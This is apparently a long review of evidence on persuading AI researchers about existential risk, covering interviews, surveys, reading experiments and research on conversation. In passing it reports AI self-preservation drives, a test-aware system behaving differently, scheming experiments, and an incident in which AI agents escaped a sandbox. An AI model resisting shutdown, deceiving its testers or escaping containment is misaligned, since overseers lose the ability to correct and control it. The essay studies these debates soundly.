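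A reply rate of 95 per cent suggests that few people had found the interview unpleasant. The 51 per cent who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs may have become more concerned about AI, taken a new interest in the topic, or grown more convinced that the worries are overblown. Among those who had called the alignment argument valid, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, against about 60 per cent of the others. With groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to treat 51 per cent as the share whom Gates persuaded.

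The researchers were also reporting on themselves to someone they had met and perhaps liked. There was no control group either. Between the interviews and the email, OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 and Google announced PaLM, a language model much larger than GPT-3. Some researchers might have changed their beliefs that spring without speaking to Gates. A better test would interview a random half of the volunteers only about their own research, then send everyone the same email.

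Gates also asked some people during the interview whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 of 58 (41 per cent) said yes. That share is too high as an estimate for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds. Skipping them probably helped keep the conversations friendly, but it removed many likely "no" answers. If everyone Gates didn't ask would have said no, the share for the whole group would be 25 per cent.

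### Predicting who will be interested

Gates later spent more than 40 hours looking for signs of which researchers would take an interest in alignment. The clearest pattern, unsurprisingly, was that researchers who never expected very general AI were less likely to accept the arguments about its dangers. None of them expressed interest in alignment research, but Gates had seldom asked them about it, so this is less informative than it sounds.

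People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). People with a higher h-index, a measure of how much others cite a researcher's work, were also more likely to accept both. Computer vision researchers were more sceptical than people working on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, but Gates warned that the results by subfield were too chaotic to trust. Gates did not adjust any of the correlations for the number of comparisons, and some would look impressive by chance.

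Researchers who said at the time that the interview had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Both answers are self-reports, though, and an agreeable person might say yes to both. Researchers' opinions of the arguments didn't help predict whether the interview would have a lasting effect.

Stated interest in alignment research did not predict later action at work. Of the 55 people Gates asked, 13 were potentially interested, and most of them wanted to learn more or to find a specific problem close to their own skills. Eleven of the 13 answered the follow-up, and none had taken any new action at work, compared with 25 per cent of those who had said they were not interested. If the interested people had acted at the same rate, the chance of none of the 11 doing so would be 0.75^11, or about 4 per cent. The result may still be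 due to chance, but an organiser shouldn't count polite interest at the end of a conversation as a success.

### Talking to academics about safety

Marius Hobbhahn had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety while he was a master's and doctoral student in Tübingen, mostly with other doctoral students. They ranged from long discussions to short chats beside a poster. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) reports that most people were more open to the subject than he had expected. But they disliked alarmism and were less likely to take him seriously if he began with existential risk. They were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to find out what happens inside a neural network.

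Hobbhahn at first tried to convince people to work on AI safety, but later he tried only to explain why some people do. He found that this made him more willing to take criticism, and he thought it made his listeners feel less pressured, which fits the research on reactance. The academics also pointed him to work on robustness and interpretability that he hadn't known about.

Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they did. Doctoral students need publications, and many preferred to relabel their existing projects as safety research. In a later review of the post, Hobbhahn wrote that he had since spoken more with lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and that people seemed much more receptive. He guessed that fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed their actions. Gates's figure of 15 per cent is a little higher, but it counts any new action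 at work, however small.

The two accounts differ on seniority. The most dismissive people Hobbhahn met were postdocs and professors, whereas Gates found more acceptance among highly cited researchers. Hobbhahn was a student at the time and spoke to only a handful of professors, and the researchers in Gates's sample had volunteered for a paid conversation. I wouldn't draw a conclusion about senior researchers from either account.

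One reader of the post objected that leaving out existential risk would preserve the confusion about what "AI safety" means. Hobbhahn replied that he advised only against *starting* with it, and that many of his conversations reached it after about half an hour. This approach seems fair if the technical problem really is one of the speaker's concerns. If it is only a pretext for bringing up extinction later, the academic may feel tricked.

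His account gives one person's impressions, without transcripts or counts of who agreed. He never compared how similar people responded to different openings, and he became more experienced and more senior as his pitch changed.

### A sceptic's experience

In 2024 the AI safety researchers Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre publicly asked for conversations with people who doubted that AI could take control from humanity. Unlike Gates, they announced their purpose. They planned to explain why they were worried, then listen to questions and objections. One sceptic described the result in a blog post, *AI Safety*.

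The sceptic thought the format was great. Ladish and Tyre presented specific arguments and seemed most interested in which premises he found implausible. He mostly agreed with their description of current AI but doubted some of the steps from there to catastrophe. He argued that groups of AI systems might have trouble coordinating, as groups of people do. He also thought it would be hard for an AI system to get good feedback on whether it was improving, since real-world feedback is slow.

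He ended the conversation still sceptical, so if Ladish and Tyre wanted to persuade him, they failed. But he asked them for reading recommendations, studied an essay series by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and wrote down two claims in it that he doubted. One was that AI systems could be far better than humans at learning from each other. The conversation thus led to something close to a crux. He had also answered a public call for sceptics who wanted to talk, so a professor who deletes such invitations might have enjoyed the same hour much less.

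One interviewee said that he had thought little about the philosophical questions and relied on what experts generally believe. An interviewer who hears "I don't think this is likely" can't assume that the researcher has an argument for it. Sometimes the reason is that most people the researcher respects don't seem worried.

### Questions and receptive wording

In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) suspected that the interviewer's manner matters a great deal. Gates writes that the relationship between interviewer and researcher affects openness separately from the strength of the arguments, as a similar relationship does in therapy. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea in experiments, though not on AI risk or with AI researchers.

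Frances Chen, Julia Minson and Zakary Tormala (2010) studied elaboration questions, which ask someone to say more about their view. In one study, people heard a speaker argue against their opinion, and some were told to prepare such questions. According to the abstract quoted in *How To Easily Be More Likable And Make People More Receptive* (2011), those who prepared questions were more open to a conversation with the speaker, thought better of people who typically hold the speaker's view, and judged the speaker's conclusions more valid. Preparing good questions may therefore increase the interviewer's open-mindedness as much as the researcher's.

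People also seem to enjoy being asked follow-up questions. Karen Huang and colleagues (2017) found that people liked conversation partners more if they asked more questions, especially follow-up questions. They ran two experiments with strangers getting to know each other and also studied speed daters. Two other psychologists disputed the speed-dating analysis, and Huang's team replied in *It helps to ask* (2019) that the critics had tested the wrong variables. None of the conversations studied were arguments about whether someone's work is dangerous.

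The closest evidence on arguments concerns "conversational receptiveness", or wording that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm to recognise it. When government executives discussed contentious policies, those who scored high were more desirable to their opponents as teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness didn't predict this, so interviewers' feeling of having been open-minded is not good evidence of how they came across. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptively at the start of a dispute received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them.

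*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* describes the updated version of the algorithm, in which expressions of agreement (with a weight of 0.263) and acknowledgement (0.255), such as "I see your point about", raise the score most. Hedges such as "perhaps" raise it a little (0.037). Negations such as "would not" lower the score (−0.071), as do limiting words such as "just" and "only" (−0.053). Saying "I don't agree" lowers it less than either (−0.023), and giving reasons with "because" barely lowers it (−0.004). An interviewer can therefore disagree, and explain why, without sounding closed-minded.

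The same work, with 17,184 participants across all its studies, tested whether opponents respond to receptive wording in kind or take advantage of it. Training one person in receptive wording also made their political opponent write more receptively. Hedging by one person could lead the other to acknowledge more or negate less, so the opponents weren't only copying phrases. A single receptive message also improved how people rated the writer, and the team replicated this effect.

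These experiments mostly measured how people talk and what they think of each other. In the 2020 experiments, people rated receptive messages as more persuasive, but this doesn't show that the messages persuaded them. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment on online debates in Britain and the United States that gave more than 3,000 people counterarguments varying in tone, evidence and source. People were less polarised after a counterargument from a supporter of their own party, but whether the counterargument was respectful or cited evidence made no detectable difference to polarisation.

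This lends some support to Gates's suspicion that an interviewer needs to belong to the researcher's group in some way, though the relevant group is probably professional rather than demographic. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, which found no reliable advantage for persuaders who shared traits such as race or gender with the people they spoke to. A machine learning researcher might well listen more readily to another, but nobody seems to have tested that directly.

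### Listening, stories and persuasion

Guy Itzchakov studies what happens to speakers when someone listens to them well, which means paying attention, trying to understand and not judging. In one experiment, which he describes in Psyche's *Why listening well can make disagreements less damaging*, business students talked about their ability to become managers. Those with a good listener were more willing to admit weaknesses as well as strengths, although the listener wasn't disagreeing with them.

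In *Listening to understand*, Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) tested listeners who disagreed with the speaker. In four experiments, one with a video and three with live conversations, speakers with a better listener reflected on their attitudes less defensively and ended up with less extreme ones. *The effects of listening on speaker and listener*, a school-wide study of people discussing their character strengths, found only small benefits and no reduction in anxiety, perhaps because most people listen well to such an agreeable topic anyway.

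A person can become less extreme without moving towards the listener's argument. The best evidence on whether people do move towards it comes from political canvassing. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that a ten-minute doorstep conversation, in which canvassers listened without judging and talked about personal experiences, reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Their study was a new attempt at an experiment by another team, whose paper had been retracted over falsified data.

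Broockman and Kalla then ran three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places in the United States. In the first, conversations that relied on arguments alone did not change voters' views of unauthorised immigrants, but otherwise identical conversations that included a non-judgemental exchange of stories shifted them by 0.08 standard deviations. The effect lasted at least four months. This puts the average person who had the conversation with stories ahead of about 53 per cent of those who didn't. An effect of this size may be worth the effort across thousands of voters, but it could not be detected in a single interview.

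Those conversations combined listening with stories, so they could not show which one mattered. *Listen for a change* (2025) tested their effects separately. Professional canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The experimenters randomly decided whether each canvasser told a persuasive story about an immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practised high-quality listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and the change lasted at least five weeks. High-quality listening did not make the story more effective, but it did make people think better of the canvasser and consider the issue more carefully. The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025) reports that it also reduced defensiveness.

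This mostly suits interviewers who want to measure AI researchers' views, because listening well makes a conversation more pleasant and thoughtful without apparently pushing people towards the interviewer's opinion. It may disappoint people doing outreach. The canvassers' stories were about people whom voters might come to understand better, whereas a story about an AI takeover describes an event that has not happened. Someone doing outreach may be tempted to tell such a story anyway, but a vivid scenario might raise a researcher's p(doom) just because it is easy to picture, as naming loss of control may have done in ESPAI, and not because it gives them new evidence.

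### A precedent in the life sciences

In the 2000s Brian Rappert, a sociologist, and Malcolm Dando, a specialist in biological weapons, took a similar approach with life scientists. They held dozens of seminars in Britain and other countries about how others might misuse the scientists' research. They usually spoke in university departments, to people who had not chosen biosecurity as a subject.

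Rappert and Dando built the discussion around real cases. In one, Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that the modified virus killed even vaccinated mice. They asked the audience whether the scientists should have published the result and whether some experiments should not be done. Most participants knew little about the debate over misuse or the international treaty banning biological weapons, and many doubted that their own work added to the danger. A common view was that open publication helps defenders and that others would make the same discoveries anyway.

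Like Gates's interviews, the seminars were meant both to teach and to find out what scientists thought. They started from a published experiment, which let biologists argue about a concrete decision that a colleague had faced. Someone running a seminar for AI researchers could likewise start with the Hugging Face break-in by asking what the testers should have done differently, and ask about extinction later. In a group discussion, unlike a private interview, participants hear each other and may be reluctant to disagree with a senior colleague.

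The comparison is limited because the mousepox result existed and anyone could read it, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether the most dangerous systems are possible. The seminars can suggest how to start a conversation with scientists about harm from their field, but not how likely such a conversation is to change their work.

### The same argument, put in two ways

Suppose a researcher says that companies will test AI systems thoroughly before releasing them, a common answer in Gates's interviews. A pointed interviewer might reply, "That won't work. A clever system would just behave well until you let it out, so how can you justify building one?"

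An exploratory interviewer could make the same argument by saying, "I see your point, and testing would probably catch a lot. Some people worry that a system might behave differently if it can tell it's being tested. How would you find out whether that was happening?"

The exploratory reply starts with an acknowledgement and a hedge, while the pointed one contains a negation and the word "just". Yeomans and colleagues would expect the researcher to think better of whoever gave the exploratory reply, and perhaps to answer in a similar style. "Some people worry" follows Hobbhahn's advice to explain a concern without demanding agreement, but an interviewer who shares the worry should say so when asked.

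The closing questions differ most. "How can you justify building one?" invites the bolstering that Tetlock and colleagues observed. "How would you find out?" is a follow-up question about a technical problem, the kind of topic that the academics Hobbhahn spoke to liked. It also resembles the approach of Ladish and Tyre, whose interest in exactly which step the sceptic doubted was something he valued.

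The canvassing results give little reason to expect that the kinder wording alone will raise the researcher's risk estimate. It is more likely to keep the conversation going. If the researcher then describes an experiment that would show whether a system behaves differently when it is being tested, the interviewer can ask which result would change the researcher's estimate, and by how much.

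## Which arguments and texts researchers find convincing

People who worry about AI risk often suspect that sceptical researchers haven't heard the arguments. If so, a good text could resolve much of the disagreement, but more reading will do little to persuade sceptics who already know the arguments and reject them.

Severin Field surveyed researchers during a fellowship in Cambridge for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 answered. Of the respondents, 66 per cent were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked in AI safety. Most of the AI safety group came from the same fellowship as Field.

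### Tools and agents

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections raised in 42 of Vael Gates's interviews. The answers fell into two groups. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

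| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

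These tendencies overlap. Since 43 per cent thought the risks were overstated and 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Safety researchers and academics differed little on whether AI systems will want to preserve themselves (a gap of 0.36) but a great deal on whether people could turn them off anyway (1.64). The sample included so few safety researchers that this could be due to chance, but it suggests that arguments about whether people could turn AI systems off would address the disagreement more directly than arguments about what those systems will want.

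### Does unfamiliarity make people sceptical?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the general idea behind the argument about avoiding shutdown that Gates put to researchers. The less familiar they were with this term, the more they tended to think the risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Of those who knew "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15 per cent believed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

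In the survey, 21 per cent of the experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16 per cent or so knew a little about it. So at least 37 per cent had heard of it, and probably more. The survey's own abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it, so the error is likely to spread.

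Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises, but the correlation of −0.23 can't show this. It accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers, and the influence could run the other way, because people who find the subject worrying are more likely to read about it than people who find it silly.

The safety researchers alone could also account for most of the correlation. They know the vocabulary from their work, which they chose at least partly because they were concerned. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale, and familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents, the overall correlation would still be roughly −0.2. Repeating the calculation without them would show how much of the correlation remains.

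Researchers can accept an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but 63 per cent barely knew the term. At least 14 per cent must therefore have accepted the idea while barely knowing its name. ESPAI offers similar evidence, since respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk as the full sample.

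### Four texts and no clear change

Giving people information is a better way to test whether it matters. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, then had them rate the nine statements again.

The first text was an excerpt from "Of Myths and Moonshine" by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, on why machines may pursue goals their designers did not intend. The second came from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is largely about technologies other than AI. The third, from "Situational Awareness" by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a dramatic near future. The fourth was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

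Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance, and the vivid Aschenbrenner text was no more persuasive than the news story. Field thinks this suggests that the two worldviews are robust, and adds that people may be defensive and find it hard to update their beliefs.

Defensiveness is a possible explanation, but the experiment was too small to support it. Only 87 of the 111 respondents got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups of that size, a comparison of two texts has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. The stories that moved American voters on immigration had a tenth of that effect. To detect a difference of 0.2, which would be respectable for one short text, Field would have needed nearly 400 readers per text. At Field's response rate (87 readers from 1,090 emails),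 that would have taken around 20,000 invitations, as many as ESPAI sent in 2023.

The reading took less than five minutes, and some of the experts had presumably seen the arguments before. Someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change their mind when they hear it again. The result is also harder to interpret because 24 people dropped out. If the most irritated readers left, those who remained were easier to persuade, and if more people dropped out from one text's group than another's, the groups were no longer comparable.

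Respondents' comments on the texts don't sound especially defensive. They generally rated the texts fairly favourably, Russell's most of all. One critic said the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and another said it offered drama but no evidence. A peer reviewer might raise the same objections to a paper. These critics may also have been defensive, but their objections need an answer either way.

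### An audience that did move

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 was already very worried, and 89 people answered the same questions before and after. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which the two men co-wrote, reports an average rise of 6 percentage points.

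The less people had heard about the subject, the more likely they were to raise their estimate. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little, 60 per cent raised it and nobody lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22 per cent raised it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that two people are too few to show that experts tend to lower their estimates.

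The pattern fits the idea that information persuades people who lack it, but newcomers may also defer more to a confident speaker or feel more pressure to agree with him. The survey also asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, so people whom Soares had just surprised may have decided they hadn't known much before.

After the event, the less familiar audience members gave higher estimates, the reverse of what Field found. The relationship between familiarity and worry therefore depends on who is asked and what they have just heard.

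An older experiment had a similar result with written arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander gave his readers essays on AI risk with the authors' names removed. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports that average concern rose by 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Only about 10 per cent of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay, so the authors' fame explains little of the change. However, these readers had chosen to follow a blog that often discussed such ideas, and they were not a sample of AI researchers.

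### What researchers like to read

For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked about 28 authors, chosen at random from three leading machine learning conferences, to read or watch the same eight introductions to AI safety. The participants rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it. The table ranks the introductions on each measure, and those with the same rank scored about equally well.

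| Author and text | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on researchers' perceptions of AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 3 | 2 | 4 |
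| Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI alignment" | 4 | – | 4 |
| Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The readers preferred technical texts written for a machine learning audience, mostly by machine learning researchers. They complained about philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or fear, and they asked for empirical evidence. Gates and Burns note that people in effective altruism tend to like the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, so the texts that convinced people who are worried about AI risk may be a poor choice for their colleagues.

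Who wrote a text seems to affect how convincing researchers find it, but this study can't separate that effect from the effect of style, because the machine learning researchers also wrote the more technical texts. Two rankings don't fit a simple preference for insiders. Christiano, a machine learning researcher, ranked low, while Gates, who isn't one, came second with a talk about what such researchers think. Gates was also running the study, so some readers may have rated the talk more highly out of politeness. A team could separate the two effects by giving everyone the same text and varying only the author's name and job.

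Researchers may have preferred some texts partly because of their content rather than their presentation. One commenter pointed out that the two unpopular pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith were perhaps the most direct about existential risk, and commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post said that researchers might object to the content itself. If so, a gentler text gets better ratings because it leaves out the disputed claim. It may still be a good introduction to safety research, but a high rating is weak evidence of how its readers judge the risk of extinction.

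Ratings don't measure persuasion, and Gates and Burns didn't ask whether the texts had changed anyone's estimate. Russell's text was also in Field's study, where respondents liked it best of the four readings but hardly changed their answers.

### When the text includes the other side

AI Impacts has tested individual arguments on about 570 members of the American public, not on researchers. The arguments come from its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published in August 2024. The first is that humans will build systems that pursue goals independently, that humans will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be competent enough to gain power and so will end up controlling the future.

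Participants estimated their p(doom), read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated their p(doom) again. In the first small poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it, although many of those who lowered it called the argument fairly compelling. The team then removed the counterarguments for the main poll of 500 people, in which 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 points.

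AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the work as small and scrappy, and its results are uncertain. If the people whose p(doom) changed had moved up or down at random, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would turn up about 7 per cent of the time. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the ranking of the arguments is mostly noise. The study also included a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third most "compelling" of the eleven and the third worst at raising p(doom).

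The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, which matters to anyone who quotes surveys of AI researchers to the public. A commenter suggested that this was because the text gave 5 per cent as an example of experts' estimates, whereas participants had started at an average of 24 per cent and a median of 11. Someone who starts at 24 per cent and trusts experts should lower their estimate after reading that figure.

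The reversal in the first poll makes it hard to decide whether a text for researchers should include counterarguments. Leaving them out makes the text more persuasive to people who don't know them, but AI researchers already know many of them and may take the omission as ignorance or salesmanship. A 1999 meta-analysis by Daniel O'Keefe suggests including counterarguments with replies. He found that messages that raise and answer objections persuade people slightly better than one-sided messages, while messages that raise objections without answering them do slightly worse. The first poll's result fits this pattern, since its counterarguments had no replies. A reader of the AI Impacts post proposed adding a reply to each one, but nobody seems to have tried it.

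Answering the objections is also more honest, provided the answers are good. A writer who has no good answer to an objection should say so, even if that makes the text less persuasive.

### Weak arguments first

A bad argument may make people more resistant to better ones that follow. In the early 1960s William McGuire compared resistance to persuasion with immunity to disease, and called the process of building it inoculation. He and his colleagues worked with beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read a weak attack on the belief together with a refutation, and others read only reasons in its favour. Those who had read the refuted attack held on to the belief better when a stronger attack followed, even if it used different arguments. A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculation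 increased resistance by an average of 0.43 standard deviations compared with no treatment.

A researcher who first hears that machines will wake up and hate us will find that claim easy to refute. The same researcher may then use that refutation against the claim that a system has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal. One of Field's respondents dismissed the reading's forecasts because they reminded him or her of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had extrapolated from the number of transistors on a chip to human-level intelligence. Kurzweil's argument may have inoculated the respondent against the reading's argument, or the respondent may have correctly observed that the two share a flaw.

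The theory has not been tested on AI researchers, whose opinions differ from the beliefs McGuire studied, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, which his participants had never needed to defend. Everyone in the Gates and Burns study read the texts in the same order, and one commenter asked whether starting with Carlsmith changes how people react to the later texts. A study could easily test the theory by randomising the order, which would also answer the commenter's question.

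Inoculation can also affect the people doing the outreach. A course on AI risk that presents a few weak objections and refutes them may leave its students unpersuaded by the strong ones.

### Incidents and experiments

The readers in the Gates and Burns study wanted empirical evidence, and some appeared in 2026. Several people say that events have influenced their views. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), Jacob Coxon said his concern came from seeing firsthand how fast AI systems were improving. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote one of the less popular texts in the table, was on the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in and wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how its writer, who already wanted outside regulation of the companies,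 came to feel much more confident about it.

All three took the risk seriously before the break-in, or worked where many people did. Their accounts show that incidents can strengthen an existing concern, but not that incidents convince sceptics. No published study seems to compare the effect of incidents with that of arguments.

Surveys don't yet show whether the break-in changed researchers' views. ESPAI's median had already risen by December 2024, well before the break-in, and the Cybernews poll was taken after it, in October 2026. Playtech reports that nearly 40 per cent of the poll's 103 researchers wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, and that 33.3 per cent found a major risk from self-improving AI "somewhat" plausible, in addition to those who found it very plausible. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic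 risk*, describes what is probably the same poll and says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Nobody asked these researchers the same questions before July, so the poll can't show a change. AI Impacts could ask its 2024 respondents again, but their answers would also reflect almost two years of progress and publicity.

Prominent sceptics remained unconvinced in September. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that scientific claims must be falsifiable or they resemble religious ones. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that making a lethal virus takes far more than a design. He said the parts have to come together in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right surroundings, and that if this were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. In the same article, *How AI could trigger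 the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it conceivable that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing such a virus.

The break-in has little bearing on Xing's objection because it showed that agents can escape a sandbox, not that they can grow a virus. An incident can only change the minds of people who doubt the step it illustrates. Evidence about how much current systems help people with difficult laboratory work would be more relevant to Xing.

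Planned experiments can more easily address a particular doubt, but researchers have to trust whoever runs them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a group of scientists who compare experiments on AI "scheming" with studies of ape language 50 years ago, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. The group worries that a small, overlapping set of authors, already concerned about AI, may over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour. Sceptics might find the results more convincing if fellow sceptics helped design the tests.

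### Outreach as recruitment

Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Transformer that academics used to regard the AI safety community with the suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She was describing the attitude until quite recently. Safety is now a very popular topic in computer science departments, she said, and applications to one training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years. (Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the field.)

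Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues make a similar criticism in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one community, in which producing knowledge and recruiting members support each other. For example, a student may join a club, read the recommended books, take a job in AI on the community's advice, and later write papers that new students read. They examine the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

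This affects how much weight the community's agreement deserves, but it doesn't show that the community is wrong, since students of climate science also learn from committed teachers. If a hundred people believe something because they read the same ten texts, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of a hundred people who reached the belief separately. This also gives a sceptical professor a sensible reason to be wary of a reading list, and an organiser could easily mistake that wariness for defensiveness.

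Some people inside the field accept part of the criticism. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that organisers are often not experts in machine learning and may promote arguments that are compelling but flawed. It advises them not to make persuasion the goal of their conversations, to invite disagreement, and to check that participants can argue both for and against. Its reasons are partly practical, and it quotes the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who says that wrong arguments lead to wrong beliefs and then to useless solutions. The post also considers the objection that people can do useful safety work without having their own view of why it matters. That may be true of an engineer who builds better tests, but it is a weak reason to tell that engineer something false.

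Giving up on persuasion altogether would be odd for someone who believes that the danger is real. What separates a discussion from recruitment is whether the organiser could also change their mind. Probability theory is strict about this, because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose an organiser puts the risk at 20 per cent, thinks a sceptic is as likely as not to have a good answer, and would go up to 25 per cent if the answer were poor. A good answer then has to bring the organiser down to 15, since

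0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 15 = 20.

An organiser who can't name any answer that would lower their p(doom) isn't justified in raising it when a sceptic answers badly. They could write down their estimate before each round of conversations and publish how it changed, alongside everyone else's figures.

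## Bringing experts who disagree together

An organiser who promises to lower their estimate if a sceptic has a good answer can still decide afterwards that the answer wasn't good. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents research a question together and agree beforehand on what would count as a good answer. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has twice brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to discuss AI risk, the second time under similar rules, but hardly anyone changed sides.

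### Opponents as co-authors

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the method its name. He disliked the usual scientific quarrel, in which one side attacks, the other replies and nobody concedes anything. In 2001 he published experiments with an opponent, Ralph Hertwig, and with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about the error of judging a detailed event more likely than a broader one that includes it, which ESPAI's respondents may have made about loss of control. Hertwig expected the error to disappear if people counted cases instead of judging probabilities. The three agreed on the tests and ran them, but the two opponents still interpreted the results differently.

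Other collaborations ended better. In 1988, before the method had a name, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez investigated why they had got opposite results on whether people commit more to goals they help to set. They designed experiments together, with a colleague as mediator, and traced most of the difference to their instructions. Latham had explained to people why an assigned goal was reasonable, while Erez had only told them what it was. In 2023 Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth, with Mellers again as arbiter, settled a dispute about whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. They found that it stops rising only for roughly the least happy fifth of people.

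*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes adversarial collaboration as a method in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. The rules usually require each side to describe the other's view fairly and to say in advance which data would move it towards that view. A neutral umpire often enforces these rules. The method also works for politically charged questions. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies, with 6,181 participants in the United States, that tested rival hypotheses about political ideology and how well people update their beliefs in response to evidence.

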